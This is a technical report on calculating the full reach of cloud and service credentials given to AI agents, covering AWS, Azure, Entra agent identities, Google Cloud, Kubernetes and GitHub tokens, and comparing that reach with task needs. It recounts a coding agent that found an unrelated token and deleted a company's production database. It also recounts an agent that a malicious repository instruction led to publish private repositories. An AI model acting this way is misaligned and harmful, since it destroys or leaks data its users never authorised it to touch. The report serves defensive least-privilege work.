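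Hu and Khurshid built a second version of TAC for customers who don't want to show an outside auditor their whole configuration. The customer chooses which entities to reveal, then responds to queries about whether a particular entity has a particular permission. The customer can answer yes or no, or decline. The program adds each "yes" to the graph and propagates permissions as before, using only confirmed facts.

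There are thousands of possible questions, so Hu and Khurshid trained a neural network to choose which to ask, penalising it for each question it asked before finding a path. With simulated customers, the program missed 57% of the paths in the synthetic tasks when it could ask 10 of about 8,400 possible questions, and 27% when it could ask 100. The best of the four alternative designs missed 59% with 100 questions. The program found the paths in both real configurations within 60 questions.

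An auditor can use this version to find problems, but not to set an upper bound on what a credential can reach. If the program finds nothing, the customer may have declined to answer a question that would have revealed a problem. The operator of an agent usually has access to the account's policies and is better off analysing all of them.

### Searching one step at a time

Shevrin and Margalit use bounded model checking, which searches for a sequence of actions up to a given length. Their model includes the current state of the account and the list of identities an attacker controls. Each action changes one or the other. The program writes a formula that is true if some single action reaches the target, and gives it to a solver. If the solver finds no such action, the program tries sequences of two actions, then three, and so on.

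Unlike the flow graph, this model can represent losing access. It determines whether each action is allowed by combining identity-based policies, resource-based policies, permissions boundaries and service control policies. It leaves out session policies because an attacker would gain nothing by adding one. If an agent's session already has such a policy, however, the model may overstate that agent's reach.

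When an attacker can replace a policy, the program assumes that the new policy allows everything. It also treats conditions it doesn't recognise in the attacker's favour, assuming that those on allow statements are met and those on deny statements are not. The program may therefore report paths that don't work in practice, but it won't miss a path because it didn't recognise a condition.

A denial on a single role may protect little, as in one of their examples. A role can manage all roles whose names begin with `dept2/`, except itself. Only roles whose names begin with `dept1/` can read the classified files in a bucket. The `dept2` role can create another role in its department, give it broad permissions and act through it. The new role can't read the files at first because of its name, but it has permission to remove the bucket's policy, and after that it can read them.

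A program that ignores denials would report this access too, but it would do so even if nobody could remove the bucket's policy. Shevrin and Margalit's model can distinguish these two cases.

The method was tested on data from a large financial institution with about 100 cloud accounts. In single accounts with 200 to 700 resources, the program took under 40 seconds to find paths of up to five steps that had been planted for the test. A search for a two-step path across 80 accounts took about six and a half minutes.

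The institution's security team then ran 141 searches for access to files and message queues in accounts that were not yet in production. The program found access in 99 of them. In about 60% of the results, a principal could reach the target directly, which was sometimes intended. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of all results needed fixing.

One result came from a policy that someone had apparently copied from another account. It contained a denial for a role but still had the old account's number, so the denial had no effect. The denial looked right because the new account had a role with the same name.

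Only two of the paths had five steps. Both of Hu and Khurshid's real configurations contain a path of at least five steps, so these configurations may be unusually hard, and the other tools' 100% miss rate may be a poor guide to their performance on ordinary accounts.

The other 42 searches found nothing within ten steps, which doesn't prove that no path exists. Model checking can sometimes prove this, but Shevrin and Margalit left that part out of their program. The model also covers only some of the actions that can lead to escalation, mostly those on a list from Rhino Security Labs. Hu and Khurshid say that it misses delegation entirely, though they couldn't test this because the program isn't public.

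### Graphs with checked edges

Another approach is to determine which identity can do what to which resource, and then search the resulting graph for paths. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, by Xu, Guo and colleagues, describes Security Invariants, a tool Amazon uses internally to do this. Zelkova checks the policies to decide whether each access edge exists, and a second program searches the graph for combinations that break Amazon's security rules.

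In their example, role R1 can assume R2, R2 can assume R3, and R3 can attach policies to R1. Because the path leads back to R1, a tool that only looks for access to new identities might not report it, even though R1 can use it to give itself administrator permissions.

Security Invariants can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. The teams that received its findings marked 7% of them as not useful, mostly because some other control already dealt with the problem. Only 0.1% were errors by the tool. These figures cover more than 100 kinds of check, including missing encryption and logging, so they don't measure escalation paths specifically. They also don't measure how many problems the tool missed.

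AWSHound makes a similar graph available outside Amazon. It downloads a company's policies, evaluates them offline and passes the graph to BloodHound, an existing program for finding attack paths. It adds an edge for access only if the principal's effective permissions allow the action, taking into account organisation policies, permissions boundaries and any relevant resource policy.

The path search follows only 36 of the 156 kinds of edge. For example, a trust policy that names a user produces an edge, but the search does not follow it because the user may also need permission to take on the role. A separate edge shows that both requirements are met. The search also stops at encryption keys, since decrypting data does not give the attacker another identity. An operator who wants the full reach also has to look at the edges the search skips, because the data itself may need protecting.

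Some edges stand for several permissions that are dangerous only together. An identity that can create a role, give it permissions and assume it effectively has administrator access, even if the account has no powerful role yet. In this case, AWSHound draws one edge to the whole account and records which policy allows each step. Someone has to add each combination to the tool by hand, as with TAC's templates.

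AWSHound treats unknown conditions much as Shevrin and Margalit do, and lists them on the edge for a person to check. If it can't read an encryption key's policy, however, it treats the policy as granting nothing, so the graph can omit real access. It collects data on S3 buckets only if the user asks for it, and it doesn't yet support Bedrock, the AWS service family that includes AgentCore, though support is planned. In one organisation with over 500 accounts, it produced about 10.5 million edges in roughly 15 minutes.

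| Tool | What an edge or step means | Denials and limits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | Permissions can pass between two entities | Not in the graph | Not in the graph |
| Model checker by Shevrin and Margalit | An action changes the account or gives access to an identity | Checked at each step, except session policies | Unknown ones favour the attacker |
| Security Invariants | One resource can access another | Zelkova checks the access policies | Part of Zelkova's formula |
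| AWSHound | A principal can perform an action on a resource, or two things are related | Checked before it draws an access edge | Unknown ones favour the attacker and appear on the edge |

Several companies sell attack-path graphs. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) introduces a commercial product that covers over 150 kinds of relationship and evaluates the same main types of policy as AWSHound. SpecterOps says false positives are close to zero but gives no test results. Token Security's graph includes AI agents as well as roles and human users, and its paths span AWS, Azure and other services.

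AWS added a feature of this kind to Security Hub in July 2026, according to AWSInsider's *Release Radar* (2026). It analyses the effective permissions of identities associated with an exposed resource and looks for escalation paths to other resources. AWS's *Viewing exposures in Security Hub with the potential attack path graph* explains that users open the graph from an exposure finding. The feature is therefore less suited to an agent whose role has wide reach but whose resources have no known exposure.

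### What `report-agent` can reach through `report-export`

For the invented account, the analyst can follow the paths by hand. The procedure starts with a list containing only `report-agent`:

1. Calculate the effective permissions of every identity on the list.
2. Add any identity that those permissions make it possible to act as.
3. Repeat until the list stops growing.

If an identity on the list could also change policies, the analyst would have to recalculate the permissions under the most permissive policies that identity could write. Neither role in this account can change policies.

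The first round adds `export-role`, because `report-agent` can both update and invoke `report-export`. The second round adds nothing, because `export-role` can read, write and delete objects but can't update functions or take on other roles.

The analyst now decides requests with `export-role` as the principal. As a formula, its effective permissions are:

```
X = (a = read OR a = write OR a = delete) AND r matches sales-*/*
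    AND NOT ( (a = write OR a = delete) AND r matches sales-archive/* )
```

The first line comes from the policy on `export-role` and the second from the organisation policy. The denial on `sales-payroll` doesn't appear because it belongs to the policy on `report-agent`, which AWS doesn't check when the function makes a request. A solver searching for a request in *X* to `sales-payroll` will therefore find one. The earlier proof that `report-agent` cannot access the bucket as itself is still correct.

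The organisation policy applies to every principal in the account, so it still blocks writing and deleting in `sales-archive`. The agent's full reach is the union of *E*, its own effective permissions, and *X*:

| | As `report-agent` | Including `report-export` |
|---|---|---|
| Objects it can read | 582,000 | 585,000 |
| Objects it can overwrite | 102,000 | 105,000 |
| Objects it can delete | 0 | 105,000 |
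| Payroll objects it can read or destroy | 0 | 3,000 |
| Archive objects it can destroy | 0 | 0 |

Because object versioning is off, the total that the agent can destroy is:

90,000 + 12,000 + 3,000 = 105,000 objects

The increase from 102,000 looks small, but the extra 3,000 objects are the payroll files that somebody had specifically tried to protect.

A flow graph built from the allow statements alone would give a total of 585,000, because it would leave out the organisation policy and so include the archive. An analyst who assumed that the agent's own denial still applied would get 102,000 and miss the payroll files. To get the right number, the analyst has to evaluate the policies separately for each identity before combining the results.

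## Azure, Google Cloud and tokens for online services

The total of 105,000 objects depends on AWS's rules. Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes also let an administrator read the policies, so an analyst can follow the same steps using each platform's own rules. Many online services instead issue tokens whose permissions nobody can read in full.

### How Azure decides a request

An Azure role is a named list of permissions, whereas an AWS role is an identity. An administrator grants access with a role assignment, which joins a principal, a role and a scope. The scope determines which resources the role applies to. It can be a management group, a subscription, a resource group or a single resource, and each level inherits assignments from the levels above it, according to Microsoft's *Understand scope for Azure RBAC*. If an agent has a role on a subscription, it has that role on every storage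 account in the subscription, including any created later. An analyst who reads only the assignments made on a storage account will miss this inherited access.

Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* describes how Azure reaches a decision. Azure first looks for deny assignments, then adds up the permissions from every role assignment that applies to the principal or its groups, including groups inside other groups. For an action *a* on a resource *r*, this amounts to:

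```
allowed = no deny assignment blocks a on r
          AND at least one role assignment meets all of these:
              r is at or below the assignment's scope
              a is in Actions but not in NotActions
              the assignment's conditions hold
```

An Azure role's definition includes two lists, `Actions` and `NotActions`. The built-in Contributor role, for example, has a single asterisk under `Actions`, and its `NotActions` include changing who has access. According to Microsoft's *Understand Azure role definitions*, the asterisk also covers actions that Azure adds in the future.

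In Azure, `NotActions` subtracts actions only from the role that contains it and doesn't deny them elsewhere. The Contributor role uses it to exclude assigning roles, but an agent that also has a second role allowing this can still assign them. In AWS, an explicit deny would block the action whichever policy allowed it.

Azure deny assignments override every grant, but as of December 2025 customers could not create them directly, according to Microsoft's *List Azure deny assignments*. They could get one only through the deny settings of a deployment stack, a set of resources that Azure manages together.

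The payroll restriction in the invented account would therefore need a different design in Azure. Suppose an administrator gave the reporting agent a storage role on a resource group containing all four sets of files. `NotActions` could not exclude payroll, because it lists actions, not resources. A condition on the assignment could exclude it, but would not affect any other assignment the agent had. It is safer to assign the role only on the orders and the reports.

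### Access to data through keys

Azure roles list the actions for managing a resource separately from data actions, which use the data inside it. In Microsoft's example, Alice has the Owner role on a subscription, which allows all management actions (`*` under `Actions`) but no data actions. She can delete a storage container (Azure's equivalent of a bucket), but by default she cannot read the files in it.

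She can, however, retrieve the storage account's access keys and use them to read the files, so reading is within her full reach even though it is outside her effective permissions. The Contributor role also allows retrieving keys, so an agent with that role can do the same unless the storage account refuses key access. An analyst who checked only data actions would report that such an agent can read nothing, and would also miss that it can delete the container, which destroys the files inside even if the agent cannot read them.

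Azure roles, which cover resources such as storage, are also separate from the roles of Microsoft Entra ID, the directory that holds a company's users, groups and applications. By default, neither kind of role gives access to what the other covers. But a Global Administrator, the most powerful Entra role, can turn on a setting that gives them the User Access Administrator role on every subscription, as Microsoft explains, and they can then make themselves Owner. The analyst has to collect both kinds of role and the groups that connect them. An agent that can change the membership of a group with an Azure role may be able to gain that role by adding itself to the group.

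### How far an Azure wildcard can spread

Azure names its actions as paths. `Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/start/action` starts a virtual machine, where `Microsoft.Compute` is the service. Customers who write their own roles can put a wildcard asterisk in the middle of a word, which Microsoft does not do in its built-in roles. Parisel (2025), in *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, shows that the results can be unpredictable. For example, the pattern `Microsoft.Aut*s/delete` matches both removing certain administrators under `Microsoft.Authorization` and deleting certificates under `Microsoft.Automation`.

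Azure publishes a finite list of actions, so finding out what a pattern covers does not require a solver. Parisel's program, Belshazaar, compares the pattern with all 15,481 management actions in the catalogue and removes those that match `NotActions`. For `Microsoft.AAD/*` without reads and deletes, it returns five actions. The answer is complete for that day's catalogue, but an analyst has to run the program again when Microsoft adds actions.

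Parisel also measures how widely a pattern spreads. The method arranges all actions in a tree, splitting each name at its dots and slashes, and defines the distance between two actions as the depth of the last branch they share:

*d*(*u*, *v*) = depth of the lowest common ancestor of *u* and *v*

The "diameter" of a pattern is the smallest *d* among the pairs of actions it matches, so a smaller diameter means a wider spread. A diameter of 1 means that the pattern matches two actions that share only the word `Microsoft` and therefore belong to different services.

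Parisel then searched for the widest pattern that could be made from each action. For each action, the program made 40 patterns by replacing a random stretch of the name with an asterisk. It kept the 20 widest, altered them to make new ones, and repeated this for ten rounds. To exclude obviously broad patterns such as `Microsoft.*`, it required the asterisk to be at least the third character after the dot. The search took about three and a half hours on a desktop computer.

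About half of the actions had a pattern with a diameter of 1, and nearly all the others had one with a diameter of 2. For fewer than 3%, even the widest pattern the search found had a diameter of 3 or more. A random search can overlook patterns, so the true share of actions with a diameter of 1 may be higher.

These percentages describe wildcards that somebody could write. Parisel did not examine roles in use, so the paper does not estimate how many customers have made this mistake. The diameter also doesn't measure harm well. `Microsoft.Cer*ister/action` has a diameter of 1 because it matches the registration of two separate services, which is fairly harmless, while `Microsoft.Authorization/*` has a diameter of 2 and lets an agent give itself any role within its scope. Belshazaar's list of actions is more useful than the score for calculating reach.

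### Microsoft's identities for agents

Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own type of identity in the directory. Microsoft says many administrator roles are designed for a person acting with careful intent, so Entra blocks agents from having some of these roles. An administrator cannot make an agent a Global Administrator or a User Administrator, or assign it a custom Entra role. Entra also blocks agents from having some permissions for Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to the directory and Microsoft 365, including the permission to change every user's account.

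These restrictions apply only within the directory. Microsoft's documentation covers Azure roles separately and lists none that agents cannot have. It only advises giving agents narrow roles, such as a reader role on a single key vault. The security company Compass Security (2026) tested the system, found no restrictions on Azure roles, and was able to assign an agent the Owner role. An agent that cannot be given permission to manage the company's users in Entra can therefore still be given permission to delete everything in an Azure subscription.

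Even inside the directory, the restrictions are looser than Microsoft's description suggests. Microsoft writes that agents can have only lower-privileged Entra roles, but its list of allowed roles includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which manage a company's email and shared files. It also writes that agents cannot have write access or control across the whole organisation, but when Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 API permissions, Entra blocked 97. Entra blocked `Application.ReadWrite.All` but allowed `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which also lets an agent add credentials to other applications. Compass Security classed six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous.

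The permissions are also hard to collect. An administrator creates agents from a template called a blueprint, and a "blueprint principal" represents the blueprint in the company's directory. An agent inherits a permission if an administrator has granted it to the blueprint principal and the blueprint allows agents to inherit it. Compass Security found that inherited permissions do not appear on the agent identity itself, so an analyst who reads only that object will miss them.

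The credentials also belong to the blueprint, so anyone with one of them can act as any agent created from that blueprint, and can create more. The credential therefore reaches at least everything that any of those agents can reach. According to Microsoft, an agent may also have a linked user account, which can join ordinary groups and inherit their permissions.

Some agents can also use a person's access. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for managing cloud systems, has a "Reader" setting that gives it only monitoring and reading roles. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, an agent with this setting requests temporary elevation when it needs to change something, and then acts on a user's behalf. Its own role assignments therefore show only what it can do without approval.

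### Google Cloud

In Google Cloud, an agent usually runs as a service account, an identity meant for software. As in Azure, a role is a list of permissions. An allow policy on a resource gives roles to principals. Resources sit in a hierarchy of organisation, folders and projects, and each inherits the policies set above it. An allow policy on a project cannot remove access that the organisation's policy grants.

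Two other types of policy can restrict access. A deny policy on an organisation, folder or project blocks particular permissions for particular principals, and overrides any allow policy. A principal access boundary limits which resources a set of principals can access at all, whatever their roles. Each type works only for the permissions that Google supports for it, so an analyst has to check that a restriction covers the action in question. Leaving that aside, the rule is:

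```
allowed = (no principal access boundary applies to the principal
           OR at least one that applies includes the resource)
          AND no deny policy blocks the request
          AND an allow policy on the resource or above it grants it
```

In Google Cloud, a principal with two principal access boundaries can use resources listed in either, whereas in AWS each type of limit must allow the request. An analyst who applied the AWS rule and counted only the resources listed in both boundaries would underestimate the credential's reach.

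Google's Policy Analyzer can list who has access to a resource or what a principal can access. An agent's operator needs the second list. The results include access through group membership, and can also include access that a principal gains by impersonating a service account.

As of 2025, however, Policy Analyzer considered only allow policies. It ignored deny policies and principal access boundaries, so it listed too much access. For example, if a company protected its payroll bucket with a deny policy, Policy Analyzer would still list the bucket as readable. It also ignored Kubernetes roles and the older access control lists that some storage buckets still use. These can grant access of their own, so an agent could read a file that Policy Analyzer did not list. Google's Policy Troubleshooter checks a single request against allow policies, deny policies and principal access boundaries,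 but nobody can run it on every possible request.

### Kubernetes

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, has roles that grant access but none that deny it. A Role applies to one namespace, a division of the cluster of machines, while a ClusterRole can apply to the whole cluster. An identity has the permissions of every role bound to it, so removing one role does not remove access that another also grants.

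The command `kubectl auth can-i --list` lists what the current identity can do in a namespace. The list can be incomplete if the cluster also uses another authorisation system, and it leaves out access the identity could gain through other identities. An agent that can create a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs software, can usually assign it any service account in the namespace and so run code with that account's permissions. The agent can also have the pod load the passwords and keys stored in the namespace, even if its own roles do not let it read them.

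### Tokens with no readable policy

To connect an agent to an online service, people often create a token on a settings page by picking from a few broad options. There may be no policy to download afterwards. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* uses GitHub as its example. If a user connects an agent through GitHub's tool server with a classic token that has the `repo` scope, the agent can use about 40 tools. Sixteen of these can write, and they work in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository needs only two tools, both read-only.

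The paper recounts a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A newer "fine-grained" token, limited to reading the public repository, would have prevented this. But people may choose a broad token because their next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

The number of tools understates the token's reach, because an agent that can run commands can bypass the tool server, as on AWS.

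An analyst can ask GitHub for much of the missing information. GitHub returns a classic token's scopes with its responses. It can also list the repositories the token's owner can access, and whether the owner can read, write to or administer each one. The effective permissions are then roughly:

*E* = { (*a*, *r*) : the token's scopes include *a*, and its owner may do *a* in repository *r* }

The second condition can change without anyone editing the token. If a colleague invites the token's owner to another repository, the agent gains access to it too.

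It remains unknown whether a repository has rules that block certain changes, which would make *E* too large. It is also unknown whether pushing code starts an automated workflow with its own credentials, which could extend the full reach well beyond *E*. The paper cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed.

Testing also reveals little about what a token can do. GitHub gives the same "not found" reply for a repository that does not exist and for a private one that the token cannot see. Testing for permission to delete is worse, because a successful test destroys the data. An analyst can run the test on a disposable repository, but the result may not hold for other repositories.

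Where a service offers no way to ask, the only sound assumption is that the token can do everything its owner's account can do.

### The PocketOS deletion

That assumption would have been right for PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for another credential and found a token for Railway, the company's hosting provider, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to delete a storage volume with a single request, and the database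 was gone nine seconds later.

The volume's backups were deleted along with it, and the newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. His customers spent the Saturday without records of who was coming to collect a car. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

Railway's account matches Crane's on the main points. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that the token gave access to everything in the account. He also concedes that Railway's settings did not make it obvious which type of token to choose.

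Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that users could not limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that Railway also had tokens for a single workspace or project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment. Abdelwahab is right that Crane's claim goes too far, but he describes these tokens by where they work and mentions detailed permissions only for outside applications that a user signs in to. A token for managing production domains would have needed access to production, and might still have been able to delete the database there.

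When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Still, the guess would have been correct if the token had worked only in staging.

A review of the credential that PocketOS meant the agent to use would have missed this token. A reviewer would have had to search the machine's files for tokens, identify this one's type, and compare what it could reach ("everything in the account") with what it was meant for ("web domains"). Even that would not have shown whether a deletion could be undone. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its programming interface removed them at once. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the interface now keeps them for 48 hours too.

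Agents often have credentials for several services. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and code may look low-risk in each system, yet be able to combine its access in ways nobody approved as a whole. The built-in tools below each cover one platform, so the analyst has to combine their results.

| Platform | Source of truth | Native analysis tool | Main blind spot |
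|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Role and deny assignments on the resource and every level above it | "Check access" in the Azure portal | Data that an agent can open with storage keys |
| Entra agent identities | Blueprint, blueprint principal and agent identity together | Permission lists for each object | Inherited permissions, which the agent identity does not show |
| Google Cloud | Allow policies, deny policies and principal access boundaries | Policy Analyzer, or Policy Troubleshooter for one request | Policy Analyzer reads only allow policies (as of 2025) |
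| Kubernetes | Roles and their bindings in the cluster | `kubectl auth can-i --list` | Code that runs as another service account |
| GitHub classic token | The token's scopes and its owner's access to each repository | Scopes in GitHub's responses, and the repository list | Workflows that run with their own credentials |
| Service with no permission query | The service's internal records | None | Which of the owner's permissions the token lacks |

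## Comparing the reach with what the task needs

A credential's reach shows what an agent could do, but to judge how much of that is excessive, the analyst also needs the intended use, *I*. Often nobody has written it down. The analyst can look up which permissions the agent has used, infer from its code which ones it could use, or ask the agent's owner to state what the task requires. These methods can give quite different answers for the same agent.

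### Permissions used in the past

Cloud infrastructure entitlement management (CIEM) tools inventory the identities in a company's cloud accounts and compare the permissions each one holds with those it has used. *The Future of CIEM in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* (Goldstein, 2025) calls this comparison "permissions gap analysis".

Defender for Cloud is Microsoft's product for securing cloud accounts, and its entitlement management covers Azure, AWS and Google Cloud. According to Microsoft, it examines users, groups, roles and service accounts, and reports:

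- inactive identities that still have access
- identities with more permissions than their actual use justifies
- identities that can reach sensitive data
- paths by which an attacker could move from one identity or resource to another

An inventory across clouds is useful for an agent with credentials on several of them.

Microsoft also used to sell a separate product, Entra Permissions Management. It ended support on 1 November 2025 and referred customers to Defender for Cloud or to another vendor, Delinea (Dadzie, 2025, *11 days remaining*). Microsoft stopped selling the product without a direct replacement, according to Miller (2025) in *Entra Permissions Management to Be Retired*, an analyst's note updated in February 2026. Other vendors also sell entitlement management as part of a larger product. Tenable's *An alternative to MS Entra Permissions Management* advertises it as one of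 eight functions in a single security platform.

In December 2025, Microsoft announced new rules for Defender's findings. According to Microsoft, Defender now identifies inactive identities by their unused role assignments instead of their sign-ins, and it checks the past 90 days instead of 45. devicebase's *Upcoming change to CIEM recommendation logic* (2025), which reproduces the announcement, adds that Defender does not assess identities created in the past 90 days as inactive, and that its entitlement findings on AWS no longer cover serverless and compute resources. Customers also have to turn on log collection before Defender can assess some AWS and Google Cloud identities.

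Microsoft expects these changes to make the findings more accurate, but they leave gaps where agents often run. The tool will not yet report an agent created last month as inactive, and it may report nothing about the permissions of an agent that runs in an AWS function.

Vendors' figures also need care. One vendor reported that identities used 1% of their permissions, but that figure depends heavily on how the vendor counts permissions. If it counts a wildcard as thousands of separate actions, an identity with that wildcard will seem to use almost none of its permissions, however busy it is.

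### Unused does not mean unneeded

Let *U* be the set of the agent's successful requests recorded in the logs. A log-based tool reports the permissions in *E* but not in *U*, whereas overprivilege is what is in *E* but not in *I*. The two differ whenever the agent has not yet used something it needs, or has used something it does not need.

Suppose a company asks its reporting agent to compare current sales with archived sales every January. In August, a tool that checks the last 90 days of activity will find no reads from the archive and may recommend removing the agent's permission to read it. If an administrator removes it, nobody may notice the problem until the comparison fails in January. Permissions for restoring backups can also go unused for long periods, and losing them is worse.

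Logs can also make an agent's needs look too large. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios. Six chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases. Such an agent's logs would show the extra permission in use, so a log-based tool would treat it as necessary. The same happens if the agent uses a permission by mistake or because an attacker told it to.

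Past use is a better guide to required access for an ordinary program that does the same job every night than for a general-purpose agent. An agent that has only needed to read so far may have to write code for its next task, or may find halfway through a task that it needs another system.

A little arithmetic shows how much a log can miss. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks require a certain permission, and that tasks are independent of each other. The chance that the permission never appears in the logs of *n* tasks is:

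0.99ⁿ

If an agent needs a permission in 1% of its tasks, the chance that the permission is absent from its logs is about 37% after 100 tasks and about 5% after 300. If the agent has 50 such permissions, an average of 18 will be absent from the logs of its first 100 tasks. These figures hold only if future tasks resemble past ones. If a user gives the agent a new kind of work, the old logs may be little help in working out which permissions it needs.

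If several agents share a role, the role's history also mixes their needs. A separate identity for each agent would avoid this. AWS previewed such identities at its re:Invent conference, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

Many companies don't have complete logs. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Without a record of every action, a company can't tell whether a permission was never used or its use wasn't logged.

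### Working out the need from code

Code analysis can establish what a program needs before anyone runs it. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, present a program called PrivLess that does this for functions on AWS Lambda:

1. PrivLess follows each function's code, including the modules it uses, and finds its calls to AWS services.
2. It looks up which permission each call requires. No cloud provider publishes a complete list, so Yeboah-Duako and Datta built one from several sources, including the data files of AWS's SDKs and its reference of valid actions. The details of a call can matter. Reading an object from S3 requires one permission, while reading a specified version of it requires another.
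3. It removes any permission that the developer did not grant. This step assumes that the application already works, so a permission missing from its policy cannot be necessary.
4. It adds back some granted permissions that the code does not visibly use, because a function can have needs that do not appear as calls. To qualify, a permission must belong to a service the function already uses and fit the way the function uses it. For example, PrivLess won't add permission to write if the function only reads. It also won't add a permission that it found another function in the application using.

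Whatever the developer granted beyond the resulting set counts as excess.

One application in the study manages a task list with five functions that share a database table. Each function needs one permission, but a single policy gives all of them the same six, so the function that lists tasks can also delete them. In total, the five functions hold 30 permissions and need five, which means 83% of the permissions they hold are unneeded.

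Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran PrivLess on 789 open-source applications from GitHub, which contained 1,293 functions. They found excess permissions in 376 of the applications, or 47.7%. In one application, 517 of the 570 permissions were for a deployment service. Another application could use an entire image recognition service that its code never called.

They also report that 18.8% of applications held unneeded permissions that could help an attacker escalate privileges, for example by taking on another role, but their own counts give 9.4%. They found such permissions in 93 of the 789 applications (11.8%) and judged that 19 of those needed them, which leaves 74. Even 9.4% is a concern, because one of these permissions can matter more than hundreds of others.

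These percentages also may not apply to companies' private accounts, which could be better or worse than the sample. Yeboah-Duako and Datta selected public GitHub projects with at least ten stars, and could analyse only those that define their permissions in a configuration file.

### What the 99.65% measures

The study's most striking figure is a "privilege reduction potential" of up to 99.65%. Yeboah-Duako and Datta calculated it by adding up the permissions of all 789 applications:

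1 − required ÷ granted = 1 − 1,896 ÷ 538,390 = 99.65%

The number of granted permissions includes every action that a wildcard covers. This gives applications with wildcards enormous weight in the total:

| | Applications | Average permissions granted | Reduction potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| With action wildcards | 184 | 2,878 | 98.69% |
| Without | 605 | 15 | 61.78% |

The 184 applications with wildcards make up less than a quarter of the sample but account for about 98% of all granted permissions. The overall figure would therefore hardly change even if most of the other applications had almost exactly the permissions they need. The medians, nine permissions granted and one required, better describe a typical application.

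The 99.65% is also a poor measure of harm because it counts actions, so permission to read one bucket and permission to read every bucket each count as one. Of the 789 applications, 354 had a policy statement covering all resources. If one of their functions needed to read a single file but could read every file in the account, this measure would show no excess. It also gives permission to list a service's settings the same weight as permission to delete a database.

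### What code analysis misses

PrivLess can also underestimate what a function needs. It does not detect calls that go through some third-party libraries, or web requests that a function sends to AWS without the SDK.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested the narrower policies on five applications, one of which failed to deploy. On AWS, they could compare 22 functions under the old and new policies, and 21 behaved the same way. But six of those 21 failed under both policies, so they provide little evidence that the new policy was sufficient. Across all the tests, including those on an AWS emulator, they attribute one failure to the narrower policy, caused by a call in third-party software that PrivLess had missed. Every request that the new policies were meant to block failed.

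Agents are harder to analyse this way. In an ordinary function, PrivLess can often trace a bucket's name to a fixed value in the code or configuration. In an agent, the language model may choose the name at run time. If the agent has a tool for running arbitrary commands, its code sets no useful limit on which AWS actions it might call.

### Declaring the task

The owner can declare the task, so that the comparison does not rely on the agent's past behaviour or its code. The intended use of `report-agent` in the invented account is such a declaration, and the owner can write it before the agent first runs.

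However, the owner has to know the task well. They can easily forget supporting permissions, such as permission to use an encryption key, and they can't foresee every step if the agent has to decide how to do the work. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, estimates of what a task requires can be too narrow as well as too broad.

If a declaration is too narrow, the agent has to keep asking for more access. The paper cites one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Perhaps most of those requests were reasonable, but a person who approves nearly everything may stop reading the prompts.

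Few organisations seem to rely on declarations. Most respondents in Zorz's survey agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when they had to choose their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the smallest share for any option. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that organisations put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio has a commercial interest here, and the survey records what people say they do, not the permissions their agents hold.

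It seems best to start with a declaration and check it against the logs and code. If the agent makes a successful request outside *I*, either the owner left something out of the declaration or the agent did something it should not have. If part of *I* goes unused for a year, the owner can say whether the task still needs it, which a tool that automatically removes unused permissions cannot determine.

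### The default role on AgentCore

If nobody declares what an agent needs, it may run with a default role designed to suit any agent. AWS offered a starter toolkit for deploying agents on AgentCore. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit creates an execution role automatically unless the developer specifies one.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, audited this role and reported its findings to AWS in November 2025. The role's policy used wildcards where it could have named the agent's own resources:

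| Resource | What the automatic role could reach | What one agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent memory, which stores conversations and context | Every agent's memory in the account | Its own memory |
| Code interpreters, which run code for agents | Every interpreter in the account | The interpreter it uses, if any |
| Container images, which hold packaged software | Every image in the account | Its own image |
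| Other agents | Permission to invoke all of them | Only those its task involves, if any |

The full reach could be larger. Code interpreters run under their own roles, so an agent that can use every interpreter can also use those roles' permissions. The other agents it can invoke may have wider access too. The container images included software unrelated to agents, so the exposure extended beyond the company's AI projects.

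AWS did not dispute what the role allowed. It told Unit 42 that such automatically created roles do not follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system", and it added a warning to its documentation. Palo Alto Networks benefits from publicising cases like this because it sells products that look for overprivileged agents, but the finding is based on the text of a policy that anyone using the toolkit could read.

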